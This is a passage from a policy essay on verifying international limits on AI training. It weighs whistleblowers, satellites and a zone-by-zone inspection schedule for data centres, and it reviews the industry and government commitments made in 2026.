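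Electricity use is a useful clue to very large sites. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full power need at least 70 megawatts before cooling, which is difficult to hide from anyone who can see the power lines. Smaller sites are harder to distinguish. A thousand chips with their cooling draw roughly a megawatt, as a factory might, and sixteen draw about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Baker and colleagues decided against power as the main thing to account for because it has many other uses, and inspectors would have to pry into all of them.

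Satellites have similar limits. They can photograph a big construction site, and infrared images may show the heat a data centre gives off, but Baker and colleagues treat satellites only as a supplement. A government could put its chips underground, under water or inside what looks like another kind of building. It could also divide them among many small sites, which is becoming more practical as developers learn to train models across several locations. Still, hiding a data centre creates new risks for the government. For example, few companies know how to build one under water, and their employees might reveal the project.

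Whistleblowing needs no new technology and can reveal small sites as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and earn rewards for reporting violations. The more people know of a violation, the more likely it is that someone will report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent with 287 people and 39 percent with 50.

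Those people would not really act independently, because a government would choose loyal staff, watch them and frighten them all in the same way. For this reason, Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear, and they say much the same about interviews and espionage. They also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a secret project needs, though the project would still need people to build and maintain the data centre. Foreign intelligence agencies don't depend on the suspected government's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them.

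When these sources point to a particular building, inspectors have to visit it. Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections and could act only by consensus. These rules seem to let either country block an inspection of its own territory. The American outline of 1962 had a similar flaw because of the Security Council veto.

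The evidence that hidden sites can be found is also strongest for sites much larger than the ones MIRI wants to control. Baker and colleagues studied violations that involve thousands of chips working for months, whereas the draft treaty would require states to find clusters of 17 chips. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, but they worry that smaller ones will become more dangerous. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could do what would take 243,000 of the same chips today. This trend is a large part of their case for restricting research as well as chips, but they would enforce those restrictions mainly through the same spies, interviews and whistleblowers.

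## Whether zone-by-zone opening would suit an AI agreement

Much AI computing takes place in large data centres that nobody hides, and two governments that wanted to limit AI would first have to agree on who could enter them. Under the American outline of 1962, inspectors would have seen more of a country as the limits on its weapons tightened. A state that would never open all its data centres on the first day of an AI agreement might accept similar terms. However, a government with a secret cluster could evade zonal inspection as easily as any other kind.

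Nobody seems to have applied Sohn's zones to AI in print. The closest plan is probably *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which introduces inspection gradually, as Sohn's did, but without zones. It leaves trial inspections of data centres until its fifth phase and recommends that inspectors visit only the largest clusters, in ways that protect trade secrets.

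### A twelve-month schedule

A zonal version might work as follows (the figures are invented). Suppose a state has two million H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in 40 large data centres. It sorts the data centres into ten groups, each with about 200,000 chips. It writes an entry for each data centre giving its location, power supply and chip serial numbers, and publishes a single hash that commits it to all 40 entries, as in the scheme designed for North Korea.

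Before the agreement takes effect, the state also fits every data centre with devices that record hashes of the work done there. It keeps the records of closed groups to itself, but publishes a hash of them each day so that it can't rewrite them later.

The agreement caps the size of any training run and lowers the cap every three months. Each time the cap is lowered, the other side chooses more groups to open.

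| Month | Largest training run allowed (operations) | Groups open | Chips within inspectors' reach | Time one group needs to reach the cap at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No cap | 0 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 10²⁷ | 1 | 200,000 | 58 days |
| 6 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 600,000 | 17 days |
| 9 | 10²⁶ | 6 | 1.2 million | 6 days |
| 12 | 10²⁵ | 10 | 2 million | 14 hours |

When the other side chooses a group, the state opens the sealed entries for it, and inspectors compare them with the chips in the racks. They then search the records, back to the first day of the agreement, for signs of a run above the cap. The group stays open to inspection from then on. Inspectors need access to more groups as the cap falls, because a closed group could exceed a lower cap sooner. One group would need about two months to exceed the first cap, but less than a day to exceed the last.

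Godber could promise to open a tenth of the zones to inspection when a tenth of the arms were given up. A cap on training has no such ratio, so the parties would have to bargain at every step over how many groups of data centres to open.

Opening groups on a timetable has an advantage over challenge inspections, because no state has to accuse another. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand challenge inspections, but according to a 2021 source that Baker and colleagues cite, none had ever taken place.

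Unlike a missile, a training run can be split across several groups. In month six, a developer could spread a forbidden run of 10²⁷ operations evenly over all ten groups. Each group would perform 10²⁶, and inspectors in the three open groups would see what looked like three legal runs. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the data entering and leaving each group, much as inspectors under Sohn's plan would have had to watch the roads between zones. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, five of which include limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Those limits would slow such a run.

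### The secrets that zones could protect

Khrushchev wanted to hide where his missiles were, but the location of a large data centre is hard to keep secret. Satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The average data centre in the schedule has 50,000. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies already know where the large ones are. A state might try to hide one under water, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) leaves open whether that would work at the scale needed to train leading models. A state would therefore gain very little by revealing the locations a few at a time.

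The total number of chips is better hidden. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. A sealed inventory would keep the true Chinese figure private until the last group opened. A country that was further behind than its rivals believed might value this secrecy, as Khrushchev probably did when he had very few missiles.

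AI developers care most about other secrets, chiefly the weights of their models and their training methods. Zones protect these badly. Opening zones in step with disarmament would have limited how many missiles inspectors could reach at once, and inspecting the bases in one zone would have revealed nothing about those in the other nine. But a developer may keep the same weights and training code in all ten groups of data centres, so a spy who copied them in the first group to open would not need to visit the rest. Zones would protect customers' data better, because any one data centre is likely to hold only part of it.

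Computing is also concentrated, which raises the same problem as Khrushchev's rocket bases. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres, and those it found in public sources held about three million frontier chips, 15 percent of the world's total. If a single campus held 800,000 of a state's two million chips, whole sites could not be divided into ten groups with equal numbers of chips. The other side would pick the group with that campus first and have access to 40 percent of the chips after opening a tenth of the groups.

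This would be less serious than it was for missiles, because the rival could see the campus anyway and the state could put its buildings in different groups. But concentration also weakens the case for zones, because 40 known buildings are few enough to inspect together if the state allows it, whereas the Soviet Union was far too big to search all at once. Zones would save more effort among the hundreds of smaller sites that a country might declare.

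### Late discoveries and hidden runs

A data centre can switch from a forbidden run to ordinary work in seconds, so an inspector who arrives with an hour's notice may see nothing wrong. The records matter far more than the visit, and they would make zones more useful than they were for missiles. In 1962, a state could have moved illegal missiles out of a zone before anyone chose it, leaving inspectors nothing to find. But if the recording devices work, moving a training run from group 4 to group 7 leaves traces in both, and both will be open to inspection within a year.

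The weak point is that the owner keeps the devices in its own buildings for up to twelve months before anyone examines them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the checks into the hardware, so that a state could prove that nobody had ever trained a model above a given size on a particular set of devices. If engineers could make that secure, a state could give the same proof for a closed group of devices as for an open one, and there would be little need for zones.

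Even perfect records may reveal a violation too late. Suppose inspectors open the last group in month 12 and find that it carried out a forbidden run in month 4. Missiles found eight months late are probably still in the country, where inspectors can demand their destruction, but a model may have been copied many times by then. Scher and colleagues point out that a government can shut down a data centre without much collateral damage, but a shutdown would only prevent the next run.

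How much it matters that some zones go unsearched depends on the purpose of the agreement. In 1962 the Americans could tolerate this in the plan's early years because a few hidden weapons would have changed little while the United States still had most of its own arsenal. The same is true of hidden chips if the aim is to slow a race. A state that secretly used 5 percent of its chips would not get far ahead of a rival with the same total number.

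But if the aim is to prevent anyone from building a certain kind of model, the remainder is dangerous from the start. Five percent of two million chips is 100,000, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Zonal inspection therefore suits an agreement on the pace of AI development much better than the ban that MIRI wants.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development without halting the training of models in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. The first stage of the 1962 outline was to last three years, longer than the delay he had in mind.

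Better training methods also weaken a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a cap has to fall by about a quarter every three months to keep the permitted models from improving. An AI agreement would need steps of a few months each, and inspectors would have to be ready when the agreement began.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale for AI audits. At the top level, auditors make short-notice visits, test sample chips to destruction and monitor continuously for deception. The scale's designers judged that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". This is perhaps the best practical argument for zones. A state could soon open one of its ten groups of data centres to inspectors who mostly count chips and read logs, while engineers worked on better equipment for the other nine.

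### The espionage objection in its modern form

Soviet delegates called inspectors spies because they might find targets. The fear today is that inspectors would find something a rival could copy, such as a better way to train models. The rival could start using that method at once, whereas the position of a missile base would be useful only in a war, and the owner might have moved the missiles by then. The developer of the training method could never undo the leak.

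The objection also now comes from the stronger power, whereas in 1962 the weaker one made it, partly to hide its weakness. On 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". He added, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was rejecting AI cooperation generally, but his reasoning would apply more strongly to letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

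Companies can be as protective of their secrets as governments. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, American drug manufacturers lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The risk of exposing secrets is greater when an AI data centre is inside a military base, since inspectors might see things unrelated to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres off military bases.

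One reply is that inspectors don't need to see the secrets if they can run their tests in a neutral data centre like the one Harack and colleagues propose. In principle this answers the objection almost completely, but nobody has built such a data centre.

Sohn's original plan suggests a reply that needs less new equipment. When the other side chose a group, the state would stop all large training runs there and move them to its closed groups. Inspectors would only have to confirm that no large run was under way, and they would never see a permitted one. Opening a tenth of the groups would remove a tenth of the state's training capacity, so access and restraint would increase together without further bargaining.

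Zone-by-zone opening suits computing better than it suited armies. No general staff wanted to leave a province undefended, but a developer hardly cares which building trains its model, and it could still use the chips in a group opened to inspection to serve paying customers. It would have to choose carefully which finished models to run there, since their weights would be in the building, and might choose older models or ones it had already published.

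The protection would end, however, once the last group opened, because large runs would then have to stop or continue in front of inspectors. Until then, the closed groups could be used to train any model, and a single group could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in two months. Sohn's version would therefore reduce the risk of espionage in the first year, but the limits would take effect more slowly.

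How much inspectors have to see depends partly on what the agreement limits. Arms inspectors make physical measurements that independent experts can check, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent way to detect in advance that an AI system will do harm. Inspectors can enforce a cap on operations largely by counting chips and measuring what they do, but to enforce a ban on dangerous abilities they would have to study the model itself, which its developer wants to protect.

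### Auditors, evaluators and foreign inspectors in 2026

In the second half of 2026 the leading American AI companies agreed to let outsiders check their work, though none of them would answer to a rival government. The broadest commitment is the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

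The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work and reports to that company's board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The US government has used stronger powers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that year to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model that officials judged similarly capable.

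Anthropic has gone further than the accord. In September Amodei committed the company to admitting resident evaluators from outside organisations, with access like that of employees. They would check whether it kept its safety promises and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They had begun work by November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He now wanted legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the general pace of development.

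An evaluator with an employee's access would learn far more than a foreign inspector who checked records in one group of data centres. If a company accepts that, its objection to inspection is probably more about whom the visitor works for than how much the visitor sees. The Joint Chiefs had a similar concern in 1962 when they asked for inspectors "fully loyal" to the side that sent them. Resident evaluators may teach companies how to work under observation, but they can't reassure Beijing about American training runs unless Beijing has some reason to believe them.

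Not everyone trusts them at home either. After the September essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

Amodei's plan also includes coordination with China, and he wrote that governments should take "the challenges of verifying compliance" seriously. But he wants the United States to maintain export controls and opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask why China should open its data centres to a government that is trying to limit the number of chips in them. Macovescu similarly worried in 1962 that one side might stop disarming after inspectors had done their work.

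Staff at AI companies have been more willing than their governments to discuss international controls. More than 1,300 of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The signatories warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter did not commit any company to admitting foreign inspectors.

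The two governments have accepted much less. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel carries only what each government decides to report. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's statement did not commit China to anything specific. By early December, neither government seems to have offered to let the other's inspectors into any of its data centres.

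IFP has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin with a trial, without first accepting a limit on AI. Each would open one group of data centres for a few weeks, with nothing secret running there, and let the other side's inspectors count the chips and test their recording devices.
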